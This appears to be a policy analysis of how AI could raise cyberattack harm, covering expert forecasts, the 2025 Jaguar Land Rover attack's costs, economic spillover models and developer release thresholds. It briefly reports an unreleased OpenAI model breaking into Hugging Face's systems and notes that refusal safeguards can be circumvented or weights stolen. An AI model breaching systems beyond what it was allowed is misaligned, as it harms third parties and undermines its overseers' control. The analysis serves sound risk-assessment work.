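| TA1, hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2, individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3, groups of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4, capable states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
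| TA5, leading states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The disagreement about the leading states matters most for the baseline. Replacing the paper's 3% with the experts' 35% would raise the total chance of an attack from 4.2% to about 34% a year. That is hard to reconcile with history, because the leading states were probably capable of an attack throughout the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. A 35% chance each year would imply about nine attacks in that period, but there was one. The states' willingness to attack may have risen since, but only four experts answered this question.

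The high figures for individuals obscure a more basic problem. The model considers only whether a class has at least one willing member, so it treats a class with five the same as a class with 500. If each willing person had a 2% chance of being able to make a worm, the chance of an attack would be about 10% with five people and almost 100% with 500. The model avoids this by assuming that everyone in a class is equally capable, so either all of them can make a worm or none can. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of actors might have been better. It would be much better for individual attackers, because AI's main effect may be to add capable people one at a time.

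### The survey

Halstead and Righetti, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the overall risk directly. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people, including eight experts, responded in July and August 2025, and 17, including four experts, responded in December and January. Participants received about $700 on average.

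The first group considered two scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI has made no further progress. In the second, a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 finds that an AI with open weights and no safeguards enables 25% of individual professionals to write elite exploits after three months of full-time work.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
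| The same, in the hypothetical case | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, in the hypothetical case | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups disagree about the size of the risk but agree that it would rise roughly three- to fivefold. Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage estimates implausible because they are at least ten times the historical average. Small probabilities of enormous losses help explain the high estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the midpoint of that range, this adds $5.5 billion to expected damage, while a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds less than $200 million. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other here changes expected damage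 by about $5 billion a year.

The ratios are probably more useful than the totals. Applying them to a historical average of about $1 billion a year gives an extra $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion, which is within the risk model's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the respondents had all read a 16-page version of the GovAI report, which may have influenced how important they thought elite exploits were, and some had also commented on drafts. The respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can check most of the forecasts because they are about a study that never took place.

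### A head start for defenders

Halstead and Righetti expect AI to speed up the development of both exploits and fixes, but to have less effect on how quickly users install the fixes. They think 90% of users of widely used software now install a fix within two weeks to three months. Risk would therefore probably rise in the first few months after a new model's release, but might fall later as companies use AI to check new software before they sell it.

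The respondents considered a plan to give defenders a head start. Four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters would get the unrestricted model four months before its weights were released to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would be safer than releasing the weights immediately, though some respondents expected little benefit. Several doubted four months was enough. If a company took two months to find and fix a serious flaw and its customers took another three to install the fix, attackers would have a month to exploit the flaw.

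Some respondents also objected that attackers could keep using the open model indefinitely. A head start helps only with flaws that defenders find during those four months, and someone might later find others by giving the model different instructions.

The alternative in the survey was to keep the weights private and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Respondents thought this would mainly stop individuals, because stronger groups could get round the refusals or steal the weights. But many worried that a group with a stolen model might sell exploits as a service, in which case an individual would need only money.

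### Forecasts made before Mythos

The survey ended in January 2026, when the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

Halstead and Righetti still don't think the hypothetical case has come true, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. None of the exploits Anthropic described fully met the definition of "elite" either. One came close, but the software it worked on runs on too few machines. Anthropic's expert teams produced these results with very large computing budgets, so an individual professional might do much worse. Even so, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos,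 with no safeguards, would be enough.

The median expert had expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029 (2030 in another part of the report). Halstead and Righetti now say that these dates "appear conservative", meaning probably too late. They did not repeat the survey or give new dates.

Mythos changes the likelihood of the hypothetical case more than the harm it would cause. The extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year applies only if the case comes true. A developer that put the chance of that happening next year at 10% would expect $100 million to $1 billion of added harm, and one that put it at 50% would expect $500 million to $5 billion. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about seven months at writing exploits, as they did on AISI's simulated networks, the case could come true years before the forecasters expected.

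A developer could test part of this by giving skilled individuals three months with an unrestricted model, as in the hypothetical study. If ten of 40 participants succeeded, the true share of such people who could succeed would be between about 13% and 41%. Each successful participant would have an exploit that might sell for millions, so the developer would need to keep the work in a secure facility and report every flaw to the software's maker. The developer should also ask participants to write a harmless version of the rest of the worm, confined to an isolated network, because that step may still stop most individuals.

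## How one company's outage spreads through an economy

A cyberattack on one company can hurt thousands of others whose computers still work. In September 2025 Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, stopped production after a cyberattack, and its suppliers lost their customer for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated the total cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, probably the most of any cyberattack in the country's history. According to RUSI's *Recording* of its launch, the insurance industry set up the Centre, a non-profit that classifies major cyber events.

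Nobody has established that the attackers were individuals or that they used AI, but the case shows how much damage one successful attack can do and how much of that damage depends on the victim.

### Five weeks without cars

*Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit*, a 2026 New York Times investigation by Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, reports that Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its own systems within hours of the attack. The shutdown kept the attackers from taking over JLR's whole network but also halted factories in England, Brazil, China, India and Slovakia. The British plants, which normally made nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, stopped production for about five weeks. Total UK car production fell by 27.1% in September, according to City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover sales tumble after cyber attack disruption*.

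Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) buys from nearly 1,000 companies directly, and thousands more supply those companies. These suppliers didn't know how long the stoppage would last. On 23 September, JLR extended the pause to 1 October (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025), but even limited production didn't resume until 8 October. A supplier then has to choose between paying idle staff and laying off people it may need again in two weeks. Some suppliers cut pay or laid people off, and at least one took out a loan with a personal guarantee.

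The stoppage also shows that a model can undercount outages if it treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, because a company may shut itself down before the attacker has finished. Suppose intruders get far enough to cause a shutdown in 3% of attempts but encrypt the company's systems in only 1%. A model that counted only the encryptions would miss two-thirds of the outages.

### Checking the £1.9 billion

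The Cyber Monitoring Centre added up JLR's lost production, its repair costs and the losses of its suppliers, dealers and other affected businesses. It put the total between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, spread over more than 5,000 UK organisations. The BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that JLR bore more than half of the cost, so the other organisations lost less than £190,000 each on average, though a loss that size could still ruin a small firm.

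Most of JLR's share can be reconstructed from the Centre's assumptions. The Centre estimated that each week without production cost the company's UK operations £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit, or about £22,000 per unbuilt vehicle. Five weeks at that rate come to £540 million. The Centre then assumed that output would recover in a straight line from 8 October to early January, so JLR would lose an average of half its normal output for about 12.5 weeks, adding about £675 million. It also assumed that JLR would make up some of the loss later by running at 120% of usual output for three months, but this had little effect on the total.

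JLR recovered faster than that. The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact* reports that production was back to normal by mid-November. If production rose in a straight line until then, the second part of JLR's loss would be about £300 million instead of £675 million. The Centre used the same production assumptions for suppliers, so its estimate of their losses would fall too. If the whole estimate shrank in proportion to lost production, it would be about £1.3 billion, which is below the bottom of the Centre's range. This correction is rough because repair costs don't depend on the recovery date and the real recovery may not have followed a straight line.

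The Centre may instead have underestimated the cost of an earlier case. It put the cost of the spring 2025 attacks on British retailers at £270 million to £440 million, while Marks & Spencer and the Co-op gave a figure of £506 million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but anyone using the Centre's estimates in a risk model should probably widen the ranges.

JLR's accounts don't show how much of its losses the attack caused. Its results for July to December 2025 were about £1.7 billion worse than a year earlier, but US tariffs, the end of its old Jaguar models and weak sales in China also contributed. Some losses may never appear in the accounts. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* that £1.9 billion may be a small fraction of the true cost,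 for example if rivals use stolen trade secrets. That is possible, but he gives no estimate.

### What we know about the attackers

Goldman and colleagues report that a Russian group carried out the attack, and that a collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which included some hackers in Britain, falsely claimed it. Their sources for the Russian group's role were five unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who also said that investigators were still examining whether the Russian state had directed or tacitly approved the attack. The attackers used ransomware with an encryption method that some of the experts had never seen. They told JLR they would be in touch within 72 hours, but never demanded money.

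The British government hasn't named anyone as responsible for the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover. UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover* reports that a former defence minister called the attack state-sponsored in July 2026, though he said this wasn't based on an official assessment. The published account of the investigation doesn't mention AI.

A single hacker may also have had a way into JLR, whose shutdown cost the country more than £1 billion. In June 2025, a hacker known as Rey, who sells access to compromised systems, published information that included an internal JLR network address. This suggested that someone was already inside the network, and JLR responded by updating software and rebuilding an old server that its factories relied on. The Russian group was already inside too. Even if Rey could not have stopped production, a more skilled buyer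 might have.

### The loan guarantee

On 28 September the UK government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5 billion, to be repaid over five years, so that JLR could keep supporting its suppliers. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* calls this the first known case of the UK government helping a company financially because of a cyberattack. The guarantee exceeded the risk limits of the UK's export credit agency, so the agency needed explicit government approval to provide it, according to Global Trade Review's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits*.

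A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to repay. If JLR had borrowed the full £1.5 billion and had a 2% chance of repaying none of it, the expected cost would have been £30 million, so adding £1.5 billion to the damage from the attack would overstate it. JLR hadn't borrowed any of the money when Not Ltd's *Government under fire as Jaguar Land Rover leaves £1.5bn state-backed loan untouched* was published, and angry suppliers accused ministers of misleading the public about how much they had done. JLR had separately arranged £500 million of funding for its supply chain. The guarantee may have reassured banks and suppliers without being used, but it's hard to know how much difference that made.

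Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, called the guarantee an "unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for when to step in, according to TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework*. Companies that expect a rescue may also spend less on security.

Companies already have too little reason to spend on security. Suppose JLR could cut its yearly chance of a major cyberattack by 0.8 percentage points by spending an extra £10 million a year. If it expected to lose £1 billion in an attack, the security would save it £8 million a year on average, less than it cost. But the country would save about £15 million a year, based on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate that the attack on JLR cost the UK £1.9 billion.

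### Small ransoms and large losses

Three earlier attacks were more clearly motivated by money, and in each the wider loss depended little on the size of the ransom. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2022 the Conti gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes payments between US insurers and medical providers, left hospitals and pharmacies unable to send claims.

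| Attack | Ransom | Wider loss |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million paid, about half of which the US later recovered | Pipeline closed for about six days; petrol shortages in several states |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million demanded, then $20 million; the government refused | About $30 million a day for businesses, by a widely quoted estimate |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $22 million paid | About $3.1 billion for UnitedHealth in 2024, plus losses at hospitals and pharmacies |
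| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No demand reported | £1.9 billion in the UK |

UnitedHealth itself lost about 140 times the ransom it paid. In Costa Rica, even the higher ransom demand was less than one day's estimated losses. Criminals set a ransom according to what they think one victim will pay, so it doesn't measure the wider loss, which depends on how many people need that victim's services.

Governments also stepped in because the victims couldn't provide what the public needed. The US government let fuel drivers work longer hours during the Colonial shutdown and paid some hospitals in advance after the attack on Change Healthcare. Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency.

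As far as anyone knows, none of these was the work of a person acting entirely alone. But Colonial's and UnitedHealth's chief executives told Congress that the intruders used stolen login details to enter remote-access systems that didn't require a second proof of identity. An individual could manage that step, with or without AI. The criminals also didn't need to reach Colonial's pipeline controls. *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025) quotes the Cyber Monitoring Centre as saying that Colonial blamed the loss of its office systems for making its control systems inoperable.

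### The inoperability model

Economists can estimate how a loss in one industry spreads to others with the inoperability input-output model. Haimes and Jiang developed it in 2001 from an older method that tracks what industries buy from each other, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022). Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector can't produce. The model has one main rule:

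**a sector's lost output = its direct loss + losses passed on by the sectors it depends on**

The loss that a disrupted sector passes on to a second sector is the disrupted sector's inoperability multiplied by a number for how much the second sector depends on it. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) uses a version that calculates this dependence from trade figures, as the share of the second sector's output that the disrupted sector buys.

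In an invented economy, truck makers buy 30% of hauliers' services, and hauliers buy 20% of the trucks. The hauliers' dependence on truck makers is therefore 0.3, and the truck makers' dependence on hauliers is 0.2. A cyberattack then directly costs truck makers 10% of their output. If *q₁* is the total loss for truck makers and *q₂* is the total loss for hauliers:

**q₁ = 10% + 0.2 × q₂**

**q₂ = 0.3 × q₁**

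The hauliers lose 3% at first, because truck makers have less to transport. They then buy fewer trucks, which costs truck makers another 0.6%, and that costs hauliers another 0.18%. Each round is smaller than the last, so the losses settle at a stable level, which *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) describes as an equilibrium. Putting the second equation into the first gives it directly:

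**q₁ = 10% / (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 10.6%**

**q₂ = 0.3 × 10.6% = 3.2%**

If each sector normally produces £10 billion a year, together they lose about £1.38 billion, compared with a direct loss of £1 billion. The result is sensitive to the dependences. If both were twice as high, truck makers would lose 13.2%, and hauliers would lose 7.9%, about two and a half times the hauliers' earlier loss.

Real versions have dozens of sectors and use a matrix, but the calculation is the same. Researchers have used the model to study the 2021 blackouts in Texas and, according to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), the effect of the September 11 attacks on air travel.

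Total lost sales overstate lost income, however, because they count parts twice. Suppose a carmaker sells a car for £40,000 and pays £25,000 for its parts. If the car isn't built, the carmaker and its suppliers lose £65,000 in sales, but the economy loses a car worth only £40,000. The Cyber Monitoring Centre avoided this double counting by measuring fixed costs and profit instead of sales. Adding its £1.9 billion figure to an input-output estimate of lost sales would count much of the harm again.

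### Stocks, substitutes and panic

The basic model leaves out stocks of finished goods, which can delay or reduce the harm. JLR sold 59,200 vehicles to dealers in the last three months of 2025, but customers bought 79,600. Dealers could keep selling cars that JLR had built earlier, even though its parts suppliers lost their orders immediately. Hospitals can't stockpile insurance approvals, which may be one reason the Change Healthcare attack hurt so quickly.

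It also assumes that nobody finds a substitute. A driver who can't get a new Land Rover may buy another make, and if that car is also British, part of the national loss disappears. More complicated models, called computable general equilibrium models, allow for substitution and for effects that grow out of proportion to their causes.

*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) uses a model of this kind to study New York's power network. In its simulations, neither a heatwave nor a cyberattack harmed other industries by itself, but together they cost the state's economy $2 million in one case and $120 million, or 2.7% of a day's output, in the most disruptive one. The inoperability model couldn't have produced this result, because it adds the effects of the two shocks, which were each zero. The researchers treat their figures as a lower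 bound. They estimated losses of just over $1,000 per megawatt-hour of missing electricity, compared with estimates of about $3,400 for New York's 1977 blackout and $9,300 for the 2003 blackout in the Northeast.

Panic buying can make a shortage worse than the lost supply alone would. During the Colonial shutdown, many drivers filled their tanks early, and petrol stations ran dry. A modeller could add this extra demand to the calculation, but couldn't use the model to predict how many people will rush to buy.

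Recovery time also has to come from outside the model. The equations treat a 3.2% loss the same whether it lasts one week or five, but five weeks may do more than five times as much harm if firms run out of cash in the third. Sector averages hide this danger, because a 3.2% loss could mean that every haulier loses a little or that one in 30 loses everything. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. If several had failed, production would have taken longer to recover, and the cost would probably have been much higher.

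### Why average damage misleads

The JLR attack cost about $2.55 billion at the exchange rate at the time. SaferAI's model estimated that a successful ransomware attack on a small company does $0.8 million of damage, so the JLR attack did as much damage as about 3,200 such attacks, or 25 years' worth at SaferAI's baseline rate. SaferAI counted only the victims' own losses, but adding their suppliers' losses would hardly make up so large a difference.

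An estimate of the average damage from an attack depends heavily on whether the data includes one whose damage spread to many other companies. Suppose 10,000 attacks succeed in a year, of which 9,990 cost £100,000 each and ten cost £200 million each. The total is about £3 billion, or £300,000 per attack, and the ten largest account for two-thirds of it. A researcher who studied 100 of these attacks at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the large ones, and would then put the average at £100,000. A model should therefore estimate the number of attacks and the damage separately for ordinary companies and for those that many others depend on.

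### How insurers handle shared suppliers

Insurers have reason to care about this because one failure can lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Their catastrophe models, first used for disasters such as hurricanes, start with a list of possible events instead of an average claim. For each event, the modellers estimate a yearly probability, work out which insured companies it would hit, and apply the terms of those companies' policies. They then simulate many thousands of years to see how often total claims exceed a given amount.

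In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 companies. Separate attacks on these companies cost the insurer about £20 million every year, and two suppliers the companies share could also fail.

| Event | Yearly chance | Customers affected | Claim per customer | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider fails | 1% | 600 | £500,000 | £300 million |
| Payroll company fails | 2% | 200 | £250,000 | £50 million |

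The two events add only £4 million a year to expected claims (£3 million and £1 million), which brings the total to £24 million. But in a year when the cloud provider failed, the insurer would owe at least £320 million, which it couldn't pay if it had set aside £100 million. Doubling the probability of both events would raise expected claims by only a sixth, to £28 million, but would make a ruinous year twice as likely. A developer that looked only at expected claims could miss most of the increase in risk.

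It is hard to find out which companies depend on which, because a company may know its cloud provider but not the smaller firms that provider relies on. If the cloud provider and the payroll company used the same login service, an attack on that service could stop both, and a model that treated the two outages as separate events would understate the losses in the worst year. Kolochenko imagines hostile states attacking 20 or 30 companies as important as JLR at the same time. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. The New York study gives some reason to expect that the combined damage would be greater than the total if each company were attacked alone.

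Insurers' models also measure what insurers pay, which can be far less than what the public loses. If a policy covers outages only after the first 12 hours, a 10-hour outage at a cloud provider costs the insurer nothing, however many businesses it stops. Wells quotes the Cyber Monitoring Centre as saying that policies typically cover a company's own losses and the failure of a supplier, but may not cover the loss of an important customer, which is what happened to JLR's suppliers. To estimate harm with an insurer's model, an AI developer would therefore need to remove the policy terms and add these uninsured losses.

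## Turning estimated harm into release decisions

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to estimate the harm it could do, then decide how much added harm is too much and who should be able to use the model. Most developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. Anterola and colleagues try to express the decision in dollars instead. They calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if access were unrestricted. Almost all the inputs to these calculations are assumptions, although the arithmetic is correct.

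### Many weak attackers or a few hardened targets

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's worry at this level is a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack. A model reaches Critical if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI worries that one actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

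High therefore covers large numbers of weak attackers, while Critical covers only attacks on well-protected targets. Other companies divide the problem differently, and the table condenses their wording as reported by the Frontier Model Forum and, for Google DeepMind, by Anterola and colleagues.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Many attacks on moderately protected targets |
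| OpenAI, Critical | Attack hardened systems without human help | Hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Large attacks; unclear for many small ones |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws | Moderately skilled attackers |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a fully patched company network automatically | Hardened targets |
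| Meta, Cyber 3 | Do widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | Many small attacks |
| Microsoft, High | Help a low- to medium-skilled attacker cause severe disruption, including to critical infrastructure | Weak attackers, important targets |

Only Microsoft's wording explicitly combines a weak attacker with critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Critical level could miss some attacks of this kind, because an important target may have poor security. A model that helped a novice break into a badly protected payment company serving 5,000 pharmacies might reach only High. OpenAI would still require safeguards against misuse before releasing that model, but it requires them during development only for models that reach Critical.

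Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is harder to interpret. If AI helped 100,000 novices do an extra $50,000 of damage each, expected harm would rise by $5 billion. That sounds like "severe scale", but none of the attacks would be "high impact". Google DeepMind does at least compare the harm with what attackers could do without generative AI. OpenAI specifies no such baseline for its cyber levels, so a model could reach High even if attackers already had equally good tools.

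Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a worrying ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison still gives the old description as Anthropic's threshold, without the caveat.

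In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, introduced safeguards and started a programme for vetted users. A company can also be cautious when no threshold requires it. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated network and triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic still restricted it to selected organisations. However, outsiders had no written rule to check that decision against, and Anthropic had not committed to making the same choice next time.

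OpenAI may soon change its levels. On 18 August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It still used the levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

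### How OpenAI applied Critical to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

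The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI gives details of only two. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems run on a huge number of machines and a developer shouldn't wait for proof on every kind of system. But it describes no test on industrial equipment, so the rating is weak evidence about whether Astra could help someone sabotage a water plant.

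It is also hard to check whether OpenAI followed its framework. The 2025 text called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards, but it left those safeguards to be defined later. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. The safeguards may well have been sufficient, but OpenAI judged them against a standard it had not published in advance.

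On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Its release shows that a model can reach the highest capability threshold and still go to the general public. The public version refuses many cyber requests, and OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The risk depends heavily on how well those restrictions work, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

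### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident.

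A cyberattack could cost far more than $1 billion and still not clearly meet that definition. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK about $2.55 billion, but much of that was lost production and profit, which may not count as damage to property. Ten thousand extortion cases costing $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but they wouldn't be a single incident. An attack on a hospital network could meet the definition through deaths and injuries even if it did little financial damage.

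OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's rules, uses the legal figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar figure is more than a hundred times the legal one. Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a Mythos-level model would add 68 times as much harm in a year as the legal figure, but less than "hundreds of billions". Developers could therefore accept the whole calculation and still disagree about whether the harm is too large.

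The law doesn't settle this disagreement. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company that writes a precise threshold therefore gives regulators more to enforce than a company that writes a vague one.

### Ten kinds of attack

To estimate the added harm, Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, carried out by five tiers of attacker from AT1 (many low-skilled people) to AT5 (states). For each kind, they calculate:

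**added harm = attempts per year without AI × extra attempts as a share of those × success rate of the extra attempts × damage per success**

For low-skill intrusion, for example, they assume 20 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 15%, or three million attempts, of which 12% succeed. Each of these 360,000 successes does $20,000 of damage, for a total of $7.2 billion. The table gives the full calculation for a Mythos-level model with public access.

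| Attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success without AI | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 10% | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.20 billion |
| AT1: low-skill intrusion, common malware | 20 million | 10% | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.20 billion |
| AT2: business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.00 billion |
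| AT2: ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| AT3: company-wide ransomware | 50,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.00 billion |
| AT3: data theft and extortion | 25,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.00 billion |
| AT4: unknown flaws, hardened organisations | 2,500 | 20% | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| AT4: attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
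| AT5: infrastructure disruption | 60 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| AT5: national-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The unrounded rows add up to $67.897 billion, which matches the published total of $67.90 billion. The 1.5% target comes from dividing $1 billion by that total, which gives 1.47%.

### What the total depends on

The 60% success rate in the AT3 rows comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated small company. The four AT1 and AT2 rows don't use the simulation. They are based on guesses about phishing, email fraud and attacks on small firms, and they contribute $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. If the model had failed all ten runs and the AT3 rows had fallen to zero, the total would still be $49.9 billion.

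The simulation is a doubtful basis for these rows anyway, because its agent started inside an undefended network, while the AT3 rows cover outside attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the AT3 success rate by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of an attack. They take most of these values from SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against a small company, and get 8.4%. They acknowledge that this is about a seventh of the 60%, but don't resolve the difference. With 8.4% in both rows, the total would be $52.4 billion.

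A larger problem is that the table counts only the harm from extra attempts, although existing criminals can use the same model. For email fraud, it raises the success rate from 17% to 20% but applies the higher rate only to the 300,000 new attempts, not to the two million that would have happened anyway. If all attackers in the first three tiers achieved the higher rates, that would add another $96.5 billion, raising the total to about $164 billion and lowering the target from 1.5% to 0.6%. The true effect should be smaller because some criminals won't adopt AI, but there is no good reason to set it to zero.

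The assumptions about the world without AI also look odd. Anterola and colleagues assume that attacks on large companies succeed 50% of the time, compared with 20% for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, though large companies usually have better security. They also assume 60 attempts a year to disrupt infrastructure, of which 10% succeed, giving six successful attacks that cost $3 billion each. Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare were famous partly because such attacks are rare. The figures look odd because Anterola and colleagues chose them to make the ten rows add up to $500 billion, as they openly say, so lowering one row means raising another.

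The $500 billion figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates of the cost of cybercrime. They scaled up a UK survey of businesses and a US survey of individuals to the whole world, and combined the results with global spending on cybersecurity. The total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

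Spending on defence doesn't belong in a table of damage from successful attacks, since companies pay for security software whether or not anyone breaks in. If $200 billion of the $500 billion were defence spending, and removing it shrank every row in proportion, the estimate of AI's added harm would fall to about $41 billion. More attacks might also lead companies to spend more on defence, but the calculation doesn't estimate that increase.

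The total added harm is also proportional to the $500 billion baseline, which is uncertain. With a baseline of $100 billion, the low end of its range, the added harm is $13.6 billion and the target is 7.4% of public access. With $1 trillion, the high end, the added harm is $135.8 billion and the target is 0.7%. Even the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI, which is surely too low as a global figure, would give about $2.3 billion of added harm. So if the other assumptions are roughly right, unrestricted public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year with any of these baselines. The 1.5% target is much less certain because it changes so much with the baseline.

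### Small attackers and infrastructure

The low figure in the infrastructure row, $0.01 billion, depends on Anterola and colleagues' assumption that a Mythos-level model would give little help with operations like these, which need rare access to the target and a long period of stealth. In their model, AI adds 1.2 attempts a year and one in 500 succeeds, or about one success every 417 years. They explain that the extra attempts come from less skilled people whom AI draws towards difficult targets, and that most of these people fail.

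That is a reasonable guess about sabotage at a large, well-run utility. It's less convincing for exposed controllers with factory passwords, or for an ordinary supplier that thousands of businesses depend on. If AI added 12 attempts a year and 1% succeeded, the figure in the infrastructure row would rise from $7 million to $360 million. The total would barely change, but the chance of a disaster would be 50 times higher.

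The comparison with the law has the same problem. Only the two AT5 rows average more than $1 billion in damage per success, and at public access AI adds one success in those rows about every 380 years. By these numbers, a Mythos-level model adds damage worth 68 times the legal figure every year but almost never causes a single incident of that size. Attacks through suppliers are the most likely exception. AI adds 0.35 successes a year there, averaging $500 million each. If one in ten of them did more than $1 billion of damage, such an incident would happen about every 29 years.

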